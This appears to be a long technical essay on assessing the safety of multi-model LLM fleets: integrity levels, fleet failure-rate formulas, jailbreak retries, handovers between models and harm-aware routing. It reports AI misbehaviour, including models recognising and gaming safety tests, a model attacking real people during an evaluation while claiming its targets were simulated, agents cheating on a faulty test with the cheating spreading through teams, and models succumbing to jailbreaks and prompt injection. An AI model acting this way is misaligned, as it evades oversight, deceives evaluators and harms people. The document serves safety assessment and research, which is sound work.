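Test awareness is therefore a reason to compare test results with behaviour in real use, rather than to ignore the tests. A company with access to real conversations can make that comparison, but an outside tester usually can't. In a fleet with models from several developers, awareness may also distort some scores more than others. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. An operator that compares an older Chinese model with a newer one may partly be measuring how well each recognises a test.

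Bad test results should be discounted less than good ones when a model may have believed it was in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

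### What the AI-specific standards require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe think this is aimed at systems that reconfigure themselves unpredictably after a fault, which would still allow AI as a normal part of the design. Either way, the entry does not help anyone assess a language model.

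ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A large language model that answers the public directly would presumably fall into the third class. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements and was still a draft in 2025.

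ISO/PAS 8800, available to carmakers since December 2024, supplements ISO 26262. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the training data throughout its life, and keep monitoring the component once cars are on the road. They must also write an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to the evidence for it. As a publicly available specification, it has an initial term of up to three years, and it was still in that term at the end of 2026.

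UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on a written safety case. Braband and Schäbe complained that its 2019 draft set out what to argue but not how to argue it. These documents make the argument for safety easier to inspect, but they don't supply a failure rate for the model.

### A level as a demand for evidence

An integrity level for a language model can specify how much evidence the operator requires before relying on the model for a given hazard. A higher level would require more clean trials, more capable attackers with more time, testers from outside the company, and a comparison of test results with real use. The levels would be ordinal. Evidence for a high level should be stronger than evidence for a low one, but nobody could convert either into a failure rate per million requests, and much the same is true of conventional software.

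Developers already use ordinal grades of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses claims graded in words to support its case on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer didn't intend. For example, it calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

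A safety grade should get worse after bad news, and it is easier to trust if the company has said in advance what would change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological threats, but asks it to make clear what higher score would have reached it. An operator that grades the models in its fleet can specify, before testing starts, which results for each hazard would lower a model's integrity level.

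## Does the least protected model set the risk of the whole fleet?

An operator who has graded every model for every hazard still doesn't know how safe the whole service is. The fleet is often safer than its worst model and sometimes less safe, so the worst model's grade isn't a reliable shortcut.

For any one hazard, let p be a model's failure rate on dangerous requests, w the share of those requests it receives, and h the harm caused by one failure. At GPT-5's launch, p on jailbreaks about non-violent crime was 6.6% for the fast model and 0.5% for the reasoning model.

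Both rates were measured on a test set, so 6.6% is not the share of would-be criminals whom ChatGPT helped. The ratio between the two models' rates also depends on the prompts. It is about 13 here, but in OpenAI's figures it is near 7 for sexual content and 22 for abuse, disinformation and hate. The calculation is only as accurate as the rates used, but it does show which of them matter.

### When users don't choose the model

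If the service splits requests among its models without regard to what users want, the fleet's failure rate R is a weighted average:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

With 10% of dangerous requests going to the fast model and 90% to the reasoning model, R is 0.1 × 6.6% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%. This is much closer to the reasoning model's 0.5% than to the fast model's 6.6%. The fast model still causes about 60% of the failures, so it is the first place to look for improvements.

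R depends heavily on the split. If the fast model gets 90% of the dangerous requests, R is 6.0%, and the worst model nearly sets the risk of the whole fleet. Operators build fleets so that cheap models can handle most of the work, so this split is at least as realistic.

One easy mistake with the formula is to set w to each model's share of all traffic instead of its share of dangerous requests. The two shares can differ because a router that sorts by difficulty may treat a short, blunt request for something illegal as easy and send it to the fast model. If the fast model gets 10% of all requests but 60% of the dangerous ones, R is 4.2% rather than 1.1%.

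The other mistake is to take p from a general test when the router sends each model a particular kind of request. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) point out in *False Floors* that expected harm is linear in the weights only for a fixed mix, which ignores what the request says. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but never on the same ones. The best possible router would avoid every failure, while the worst would fail on 10% of requests, which is worse than either model alone.

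### When users steer

Now suppose that a share *a* of the dangerous requests reaches the weakest model because the senders want it to, while the rest follow the usual split:

R = (1 − a) × average + a × maximum

Steering a fifth of the dangerous requests to the least protected model doubles the failure rate from the average of 1.1% to 2.2%. Steering all of them there (a = 1) raises it to 6.6%, and that model alone then determines the fleet's risk.

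*a* is a share of requests rather than people, and a few persistent users may send most of the dangerous requests. Anyone who picks a model from a menu or names it through an API has *a* = 1 for their own requests. If the service doesn't offer that choice, *a* depends on how easily a user can influence the router.

The formula also assumes that the attacker knows which model is weakest, but the weakest model varies with the hazard. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk, and no model came first on more than two. Averages can hide large differences between hazards. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test in which a harmful task builds up over several turns, GPT-5.3 Codex had one of the lower overall failure rates but failed every time in the loss-of-control category.

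A ranking on known hazards also doesn't carry over reliably to new ones. Bhatti and Vaddina took published results for 44 models, picked the safest model on some categories of harmful request, and checked it on the categories they had left out. It failed on about 11% of those requests, although in each check at least one of the 44 models had no failures. The operator has to know in advance which model is weak on a new hazard, while an attacker can find it by trying them all.

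### What kind of system is a fleet?

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analyzed how individual contributions combine into a public good. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applied this analysis to computer systems, using the example of a walled city. In a total-effort system, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In a weakest-link system, the wall's height is uneven and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. In a best-shot system, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

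*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a fourth case, the weakest target, in which the attacker compromises the least protected machine and leaves the others unharmed. In a weakest-link system, by contrast, one breach exposes everybody, as when a single weak password lets an intruder into a company's network.

A fleet is a total-effort system without steering, with each model's contribution weighted by its traffic, and a weakest-target system with steering. A jailbreak that works on GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't give the attacker access to Sol's capabilities, but the attacker may only need Luna. Most fleets will be a mixture of the two, in proportions given by *a*. A fleet is a weakest-link system in the strict sense only when one model's failure spreads into the work of the others, which can happen when models share a task.

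Adding a model to a fleet can lower the average failure rate but never the maximum, which matters when an operator decides whether to keep an old model. Suppose the old model fails on 20% of dangerous requests and receives 1% of them. Keeping it in the menu raises the average only from 1.1% to 1.3%, but it triples the maximum, from 6.6% to 20%.

It also affects where to spend money. Under full steering, improving the fast model helps until it reaches the reasoning model's 0.5%, after which attackers move to the reasoning model. Varian similarly finds that the best plan for a weakest-link system is equal effort from everyone, which a single operator can carry out.

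Companies that sell their models through a shared gateway have less reason to make them safe. Grossklags and colleagues show that if the attacker always succeeds against the weakest target, no fixed set of protection levels is stable, because whoever is least protected gains by becoming slightly better protected than someone else. To the extent that developers suffer the consequences of misuse, each wants to avoid having the least protected model, which requires much less protection than being safe does.

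### When attackers can try again

If an attacker's attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 49% for the fast model and 5% for the reasoning model. The reasoning model takes about 136 attempts to reach 49%. That is real protection against someone typing by hand, but a script can make that many attempts quickly unless the service limits its requests or blocks the account.

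Independence is doubtful, however, because a model's failures are mostly systematic. Results on prompt injection, a different kind of failure from a jailbreak, show how far off the formula can be. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes newer results from Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rates.

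| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and by the most where the attackers had 100 attempts, probably because some targets are much easier than others. If a model always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest, its failure rate is 5% whether the attacker tries each request once or a hundred times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own failure probability, so risk grows differently with the number of attempts when an attacker repeats one request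 than when they send new ones.

Because of this kind of variation, the formula overstates what someone can achieve by repeating a fixed method, but it may understate what they can achieve by learning from each refusal.

Simply repeating a request can be enough to get past a model's safeguards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. By a rough manual count, about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once. Automatic evaluators gave sharply different success rates for the same answers, so the measured rate can depend as much on the choice of grader as on the number of attempts.

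Retries didn't remove the differences within the GPT-5.6 family. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra, the middle model, and 43.9% for Luna. But someone who hides instructions in a web page usually can't choose which model reads it, because that depends on the victim's plan and settings. For prompt injection, the fleet's risk is therefore closer to the average across models than to Luna's rate, though users who get Luna face the higher rate.

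A fleet also lets an attacker switch to a different model when the weakest one always refuses a certain request. Suppose ten models each fail on 5% of requests. An attacker who tries all ten succeeds on 5% of requests if the models all fail on the same ones, and on 50% if no two models fail on the same request. Real fleets fall in between, because failures tend to coincide. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents and found that when two models both failed in a chain of requests, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases. The rate would be 5.4% if the positions of their first failures were independent.

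### When some failures do more harm

So far every failure has counted the same. If they differ, the fleet's expected harm per dangerous request is

w₁p₁h₁ + w₂p₂h₂ + …

and an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will look for the model with the largest p × h. That may be the best protected one.

Suppose one failure of the fast model does one unit of harm, and one failure of the reasoning model does 20, because its instructions are more likely to work. The fast model then scores 0.066 × 1 = 0.066 and the reasoning model 0.005 × 20 = 0.10. With the 10/90 split of traffic, the reasoning model accounts for about 93% of the expected harm, even though it fails far less often. The reasoning model has the higher score whenever its failures are more than about 13 times as harmful as the fast model's, because the fast model fails about 13 times as often.

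The 20 is invented, but a ratio above 13 is plausible for some hazards. OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking as high capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model that can't produce working instructions for a weapon does little damage even if it complies with every request for them. For bad advice to a person in crisis, the difference in harm between models is probably much smaller, so the model with the highest failure rate is again the one to worry about.

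Of the three quantities, h is the hardest to measure. For misuse, it depends on *uplift*, the extra ability a person gets from the model. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), large experiments on harmful uplift can take months, while new models arrive much faster. The paper proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier experiments. Human trials would be kept for spot checks and for cases where the estimate crosses a set threshold. This is sensible, but operators would be extrapolating from weaker models to the stronger ones for which h matters most.

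Even a rough estimate of h is useful for routing. *RADE* (2026) argues that a router should consider the severity of a possible failure as well as the expected quality of the answer. In terms of the formula, it should send fewer requests involving a given hazard to models with a high p × h for that hazard. In the example above, a router that considered only p would send everything to the reasoning model and increase the expected harm.

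### When models work together

All these formulas treat the models as working separately. Models that share a task can do worse than any of them would alone, and in that case even the maximum underestimates the risk.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a minimal example that tests of single models can't rule this out. In the example, a forbidden goal requires two capabilities at once, and each of two agents has only one of them, so the agents can reach the goal together but not alone.

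*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. It adds that a monitor able to read every agent's context would simplify the problem, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties. An operator can run such a monitor across its own fleet but can't see the part of a task that a user has given to a competitor's model. These proofs show that a guarantee is missing, not how often failures occur.

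Commercial coding tools often let a strong model delegate reading to a cheaper one. In experiments with such products, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that strong models rarely fell for certain forged records when they read the files themselves, but fell for them far more often when a weaker model read the files for them. The error rate of the whole system was usually closer to the weaker model's than to the stronger one's. The effect almost disappeared when the helper was as strong as the model in charge, so the helper's weakness seems to matter more than the delegation. This is a weakest-link system in the strict sense, because one model's mistake ends up in the other's answer.

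Models can also raise one another's failure rates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. Every agent in those teams was the same model, so the teams cheated far more often than even their least safe member would have alone.

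Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models therefore differ in how easily other models influence them, and testing a model on its own won't reveal that. The experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the 94% is not an estimate of the rate in deployed teams.

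### When one model takes over from another

A user combines two models whenever a conversation moves from one to the other and the first model's work goes with it, even without setting up a team of agents.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured what a weaker model gains from this. They used 500 real software problems and switched models after a set number of steps. They tried seven settings, from the number of steps within which the first model finished 5% of its runs on problems of similar difficulty to the number within which it finished half. On the problems where a switch took place, the results were:

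| Weaker model (stronger model) | Weaker model alone | Takes over with full record | Takes over with edited files only | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% | 85.8% |

With the full record, Haiku closed about half the gap to the stronger model, and Luna closed nearly four fifths of it. The edited files alone helped, but adding the record of how the stronger model had approached the problem helped more.

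Ganz and colleagues measured ability on harmless work, but in a harmful task, a handover may combine the weaker model's p with something close to the stronger model's h. Suppose the reasoning model does the innocent-looking part of the task and the fast model then takes over. If the handover closes half the gap in h between them, the fast model's h rises from 1 to 10.5, and its p × h rises from 0.066 to 0.69. That is about seven times the figure for the reasoning model alone, previously the highest in the fleet. The example assumes that the reasoning model doesn't detect that the task is leading to harm and that the fast model refuses as often as before.

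The second assumption may be too optimistic. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) found that passing a session's internal state back and forth between two models significantly raised compliance with harmful requests in 16 of 24 settings, compared with using the final model alone.

Passing on a summary instead of the whole conversation may keep bad habits from spreading, but it still passes on ability. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, however, summaries written by the stronger model left Haiku at 66.8% and Luna at 79.8%, about the same as with the full record. An operator worried about misuse therefore can't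 rely on summaries to keep the stronger model's expertise from reaching the weaker one.

The effect of a handover also varies between pairs of models. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that the better way to transfer the work depends on whether the stronger or the weaker model goes first. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that a switch that hurts performance in one direction can be neutral or helpful in the other, and that switches among GPT-5 variants made almost no difference. Both papers measured the quality of the work rather than refusals, but there is no obvious reason to expect refusals to vary less.

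A fleet of six models has 30 ordered pairs, and testing all of them for every hazard would be expensive. It makes sense to start with the switches that the service makes automatically, particularly from a stronger model to a weaker one. ChatGPT, for example, switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 when a subscriber's allowance runs out. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a fallback at Anthropic that moved users from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 when a classifier flagged their request, so the conversations that switched were the ones most likely to be dangerous.

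## How reliable is the router?

With the GPT-5 launch figures, moving most of the dangerous requests from the reasoning model to the fast one raised the fleet's failure rate from 1.1% to 6.0%. The router chooses which model handles each request, so an operator needs to know what it bases that choice on and how often it misroutes dangerous requests.

### What routers learn to predict

Most routers estimate how good each model's answer would be and what it would cost, then pick the best trade-off. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write this as choosing the model with the highest value of

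(1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost

where λ runs from 0 (only quality matters) to 1 (only cost matters). Price lists make the cost fairly easy to estimate. The quality estimate has to come from training data.

RouteLLM, a prominent open-source router, learns from preference data to predict how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one on a given request. If the probability is above a threshold, it sends the request to the strong model. Its training data include 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, plus 120,000 synthetic comparisons. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the trained router also works for new pairs of models, but less well when the quality gap between them follows a different pattern.

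Other routers learn from which models answered correctly. Developers send the same questions to every model, mark the answers, and record each model's score and cost on each question in a table. *LLMRouter* (2026) uses such a table to train and test routers, and *Routing with Generated Data* (2026) describes training on marked answers as the standard approach.

Neither kind of data contains much information about danger. The maths and coding data doesn't record whether a model should have refused. In a preference vote, people may favour the model that complied, or call it a tie if both refused, and a predicted tie favours using the cheaper model. Since the formula has no term for harm, a router can optimise it perfectly and still send every dangerous request to the least protected model.

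Routers also seem to learn less about individual requests than one might hope. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that they mostly learn broad patterns of which model is good at what. Simple methods that look up similar past questions remained competitive. Most routers also use only the current message, as Xue and colleagues point out, although 41% of a collection of a million real conversations had several turns. In their example, someone who has been discussing COVID symptoms asks "what should I eat?", and the router treats it as an ordinary question about food. It would also miss a harmful task that builds up over several messages.

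### Where five routers sent harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tests router reliability with a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized"), which covers coding, maths, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, privacy and jailbreaks. Many of the questions are deliberately easy, so a router that can judge difficulty should send them to the weak model.

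Three of the routers were versions of RouteLLM with different predictors: matrix factorization (a technique from recommender systems), BERT (a small language model from 2018) and Llama 3 8B. The other two were commercial routers on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. One chose between a small and a large Llama 3 model, and the other chose between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark includes 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection.

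| Router | Easy coding problems sent to the stronger model | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 99.8% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 24% | 69% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 7% | 10% |
| Random choice | 51% | 50% |

Three of the five routers sent at least 90% of the harmful requests to the weaker model. One did about as well as chance, and only the Llama router on Bedrock favoured the stronger model. The RouteLLM versions favoured the stronger model for coding problems, however easy, which fits the finding that routers learn topics more than difficulty.

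The harm this does depends on the pair of models. In the main safety experiment, the weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all those that didn't use a jailbreak. With the matrix factorization router, about 96% of harmful requests without a jailbreak would therefore succeed, compared with none if GPT-4o answered everything. Kassem and colleagues didn't measure how often the models on Bedrock complied, so the 10% for the Claude router describes only routing and may not indicate a safety problem.

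The cause is less clear. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data, which Kassem and colleagues take as a sign that the router's behaviour comes from that data. But they also describe such examples as mostly favouring the strong model, which would lead the router to send these requests to the strong model instead. The models are also old. Still, the result shows that a cost-saving router can be much worse than random routing on dangerous requests, and an operator who looks only at average quality and savings won't notice.

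### What if the router predicts harm?

The obvious remedy is to train the router on harm instead. Bhatti and Vaddina did this for their 44 models, using results on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automatic judges did. For each model they trained a simple predictor that estimates the chance of a harmful answer from the words of the request, and the router picked the model with the lowest

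t × predicted harm on this request + (1 − t) × average predicted harm.

The router chooses a model separately for each request when t = 1 and always serves the same model when t = 0. The value of t came from the training data, as it would have to in a real service.

As in their test of a single model chosen in advance, Bhatti and Vaddina left some of the seven categories of harm out of the training data, this time to compare that fixed model with the router. The table also shows the best fixed model in hindsight, which no operator could have identified beforehand. The figures are harm rates, averaged over 200 random pools for the smaller sizes:

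| Models in the pool | Fixed model chosen in advance | Router | Router's gain | Best fixed model in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.99% | 22.28% | 0.71 points | 18.73% |
| 3 | 19.51% | 18.13% | 1.38 points | 12.78% |
| 5 | 16.22% | 13.86% | 2.36 points | 6.54% |
| 44 | 11.27% | 8.19% | 3.08 points | 0.00% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the router's gain is 0.007 with two models and 0.031 with all 44. Almost none of it came from matching requests to models. With two models, the router sent every test request to the fixed model in about 91% of cases, and with 44 it did so in three of the five test rounds. In the remaining cases, it usually used a different single model, which happened to be safer. Picking one model by its predicted average harm accounts for 98% of the gain with two models and all of it in larger pools.

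The result for 44 models also depends on the judge. The gain is 0.010 with the Llama-based judge alone and disappears with the GPT-based one.

When the test requests came from familiar categories, as they do with a random split, the router beat even the best fixed model in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. It did better there than on new categories because its predictors were more accurate. Accuracy here means the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The predictors scored 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that a router that decides separately for each request needs a score of about 0.68 to beat the fixed model in the full pool, and 0.79 with two models. Using a text encoder with 8 billion parameters raised the score on new categories only to 0.69.

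A harm router can be worth using for requests similar to those the operator has already collected. For new kinds of harm, carefully choosing a single model works about as well and is simpler.

Minimising harm alone also encourages needless refusals. The lowest-harm model of the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate and ranked 37th on that measure. Scoring a router only on harm rewards it for sending everyone to that model, including the nurse asking about overdoses. The score needs a penalty for needless refusals, and somebody has to decide how large it should be.

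Timing is also a problem with agents, because a router usually chooses the model before the agent starts work and encounters hidden instructions in a web page or file. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router choosing in advance would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. This is partly because the best model already failed in only 0.2% of scenarios, so a fleet with more varied weaknesses might gain more.

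### A router with a guarantee

An inaccurate router might still be acceptable if the operator knew how often it could go wrong. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) offers a limit on its error rate. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set such a limit, without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution.

Uddin and Bauer's gate chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much per question. A small model scores each question for how safe it is to give to Mixtral, and the gate sends questions that score above a threshold to Mixtral. For each possible threshold, they count how many held-out questions above it Mixtral would have got wrong and GPT-4 right, and calculate an upper confidence limit on that error rate. They use the lowest threshold at which the limit stays within a tolerance α. The true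 error rate among questions sent to Mixtral should then exceed α with a probability of at most 10%.

On school maths, with the tolerated error rate (α) set at 30%, the gate sent 37% of questions to Mixtral and had an error rate of 28.0%. A threshold tuned in the usual way sent 60% to Mixtral, but its error rate of 31.7% exceeded the limit. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the limit was 20%. The gate sent 90% of questions to Mixtral, had an error rate of 19.1%, and cut costs by 87%.

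"Safety" in the paper's title means getting the right answer. A question that both models get wrong counts as safe, because sending it to GPT-4 wouldn't have helped. If an operator applied that definition to misuse, a request for a weapon that both models fulfil would also count as safe. The operator would instead have to label each request by whether the cheap model's answer was harmful, whatever the other model did.

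The tolerances would also have to be far smaller. To show with the same 90% confidence that at most one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the operator would need about 2,300 dangerous requests above the threshold with no failures, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. That is about twice the size of the whole calibration set for school maths, which had about 1,100 questions.

Uddin and Bauer provide a test of whether a gate can work at all. If a share π of requests is safe for the cheap model, the gate must let safe requests through at least

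C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

times as readily as unsafe ones. They regard a C above 2 as usually out of reach for their kind of gate. For a cheap model that is safe on 99% of dangerous requests, and a tolerance of 0.1%, C is about 10. The cheap model would have to be nearly good enough by itself before this gate could help.

Even a well-calibrated gate loses its guarantee when live requests stop resembling the calibration set, as they do when a product reaches new users or someone publishes a new jailbreak. The guarantee is also an average over all requests sent to the cheap model, so a gate could meet it while failing often on a small group, such as people in crisis among a large number of students. People can also manipulate routers into choosing a particular model, which increases the share of dangerous requests that reach the weakest model.

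A router chosen from several candidates can pass its audit and then fail in use, even when the mix of requests hasn't changed. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, set limits on the error rate and on the share of requests a router may decline, audited many candidate routers on one sample, and deployed the cheapest that passed. On fresh requests from the same source, 32% of these deployments broke a limit, because the cheapest router that passes has often passed by chance. Requiring candidates to pass by five percentage points reduced this to 7%, and a formal statistical test reduced it to 0.1%. The test approved a router in 78% of cases, compared with 92% for the simple audit. The error limits in the study were 30% or higher. A safety limit of 0.1% leaves no room for a five-point margin, so the operator would need the formal test and a lot of data.

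### What integrity level does the router need?

A router fails by choosing the wrong path, and whether that violates a safety goal depends on what is on the path.

If the weaker path isn't safe enough for a hazard, safety depends on the router's choice, so the router must meet the safety level required for that hazard. If this applies to several hazards, the router must meet the highest of their levels, which may be the highest in the fleet. In 2025, the safety of ChatGPT's crisis advice depended on its router in this way, because the router forwarded conversations with signs of distress to specialised models.

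The accuracy the router needs follows from the failure rates of the two paths. If it sends a share q of dangerous requests down the weak path by mistake, the fleet's failure rate stays below a limit T as long as

q ≤ (T − p_strong) / (p_weak − p_strong).

With the GPT-5 rates of 0.5% and 6.6%, a limit of 1% allows the router to misroute about 8% of dangerous requests, and a limit of 0.6% allows 1.6%. The best of the five routers that Kassem and colleagues tested sent 31% of harmful requests to the weaker model. Even SIL 1, the least strict level, permits failure on no more than 10% of demands. Those routers weren't designed as safety devices, and operators shouldn't use them that way.

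If every path is safe enough without the router, the router needs no integrity level and ordinary quality management is sufficient. "Safe enough" must allow for the worst possible router, which can fail more often than any single model but no more often than the sum of the paths' failure rates. With k paths and an overall failure-rate limit of T, it is therefore sufficient to hold each path to T/k. Each SIL lowers the allowed failure rate by a factor of ten, so a fleet of up to ten paths needs at most one extra level per path. The same bound covers a user who sends a request once down every path, but not one who keeps rewording it.

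The router's required level of reliability can differ between hazards. It might have no requirement for cyberattacks, because a monitor covers every path, and a high one for crisis advice, because only one model handles it well.

### Designs that ask less of the router

The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on a trained router to meet a demanding safety level. The router's errors depend on which models are in the fleet, so the operator would have to verify it again after every model change. If it keeps learning from user behaviour, as OpenAI's did, the operator would also have to check each update. There are several ways to move the requirement off the router.

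| Design | What must meet the hazard's level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The router keeps dangerous requests off weak paths | The router | Poor accuracy on new kinds of harm |
| Every path is safe by itself | Every path | Cheap models need expensive safeguards |
| A fixed rule decides which models are eligible | The rule, and the paths it allows | The rule can only use facts it can check |
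| One check covers every answer or action | The check | The check is often another trained model |

An eligibility rule splits routing into two steps. A small component first removes the models that aren't allowed to handle the request, and the ordinary router then picks among the rest by cost and quality. The rule can use facts that don't require guessing anyone's intentions, such as whether the account belongs to a minor, whether the user has passed vetting, or whether the model would have access to a customer database. The ordinary router needs no safety level as long as it can't override the rule. If it can restore a removed model when the others are busy, it is part of the safety function again.

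A check after routing has more information than the router because it can read the answer. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for controllers they can't fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a complex main controller that runs normally until a monitor detects an imminent violation of a safety limit. A simpler backup then takes over. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull. The main controller can remain unverified, but in the version described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the backup and the switching logic need verification. The switch also has to happen while the backup can still recover. For a chatbot, this means finishing the check before the user sees any dangerous part of the answer, which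 is awkward for a service that displays answers word by word.

Researchers have applied both parts of this idea to language models. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, the model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator checks whether the action is admissible and records the first test it failed. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains a component to read a finished answer, identify the kind of harm in it and pass the answer to a corrector. A version with 2 billion parameters matched or beat a general model six times its size at identifying the harm, so such a check can be small enough to run on every path.

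The arrangement doesn't qualify for an integrity level by itself, a point that *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes about Simplex designs in general. The safety case must still cover everything the parts share, such as processors and memory, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. The last two are harder to show for text than for aircraft, where an engineer can calculate when a plane must pull up.

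The operator of any router must also decide what happens when it crashes, times out or produces no clear choice. For safety, the default should be the best protected path for the hazards in question, even though a system built to save money would naturally default to the cheapest available model. That path must have enough spare capacity to take the traffic during an outage. Switching models in the middle of a conversation also adds cost. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Xue and colleagues cite, text a model has already processed costs a tenth of the normal rate, but a new model has to read the whole conversation at the full rate.

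A safer fallback model needs testing as thoroughly as the model it replaces. Bhatti and Vaddina used logged agent runs to simulate a controller that handed a task to a fallback model whenever the first model had not flagged an attack. Some models never flag anything, so the controller handed over 94% to 98% of tasks, and the harm depended almost entirely on which attacks the fallback could resist.

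## Is a risky request safer with a less capable model?

Anthropic sends some dangerous requests to a model that could do less damage by answering, rather than to the model most likely to refuse. "Our safeguards are built to match the capabilities of a model," according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The most capable models get the strictest classifiers, and many of the requests those classifiers catch go to a model that Anthropic thinks doesn't need them.

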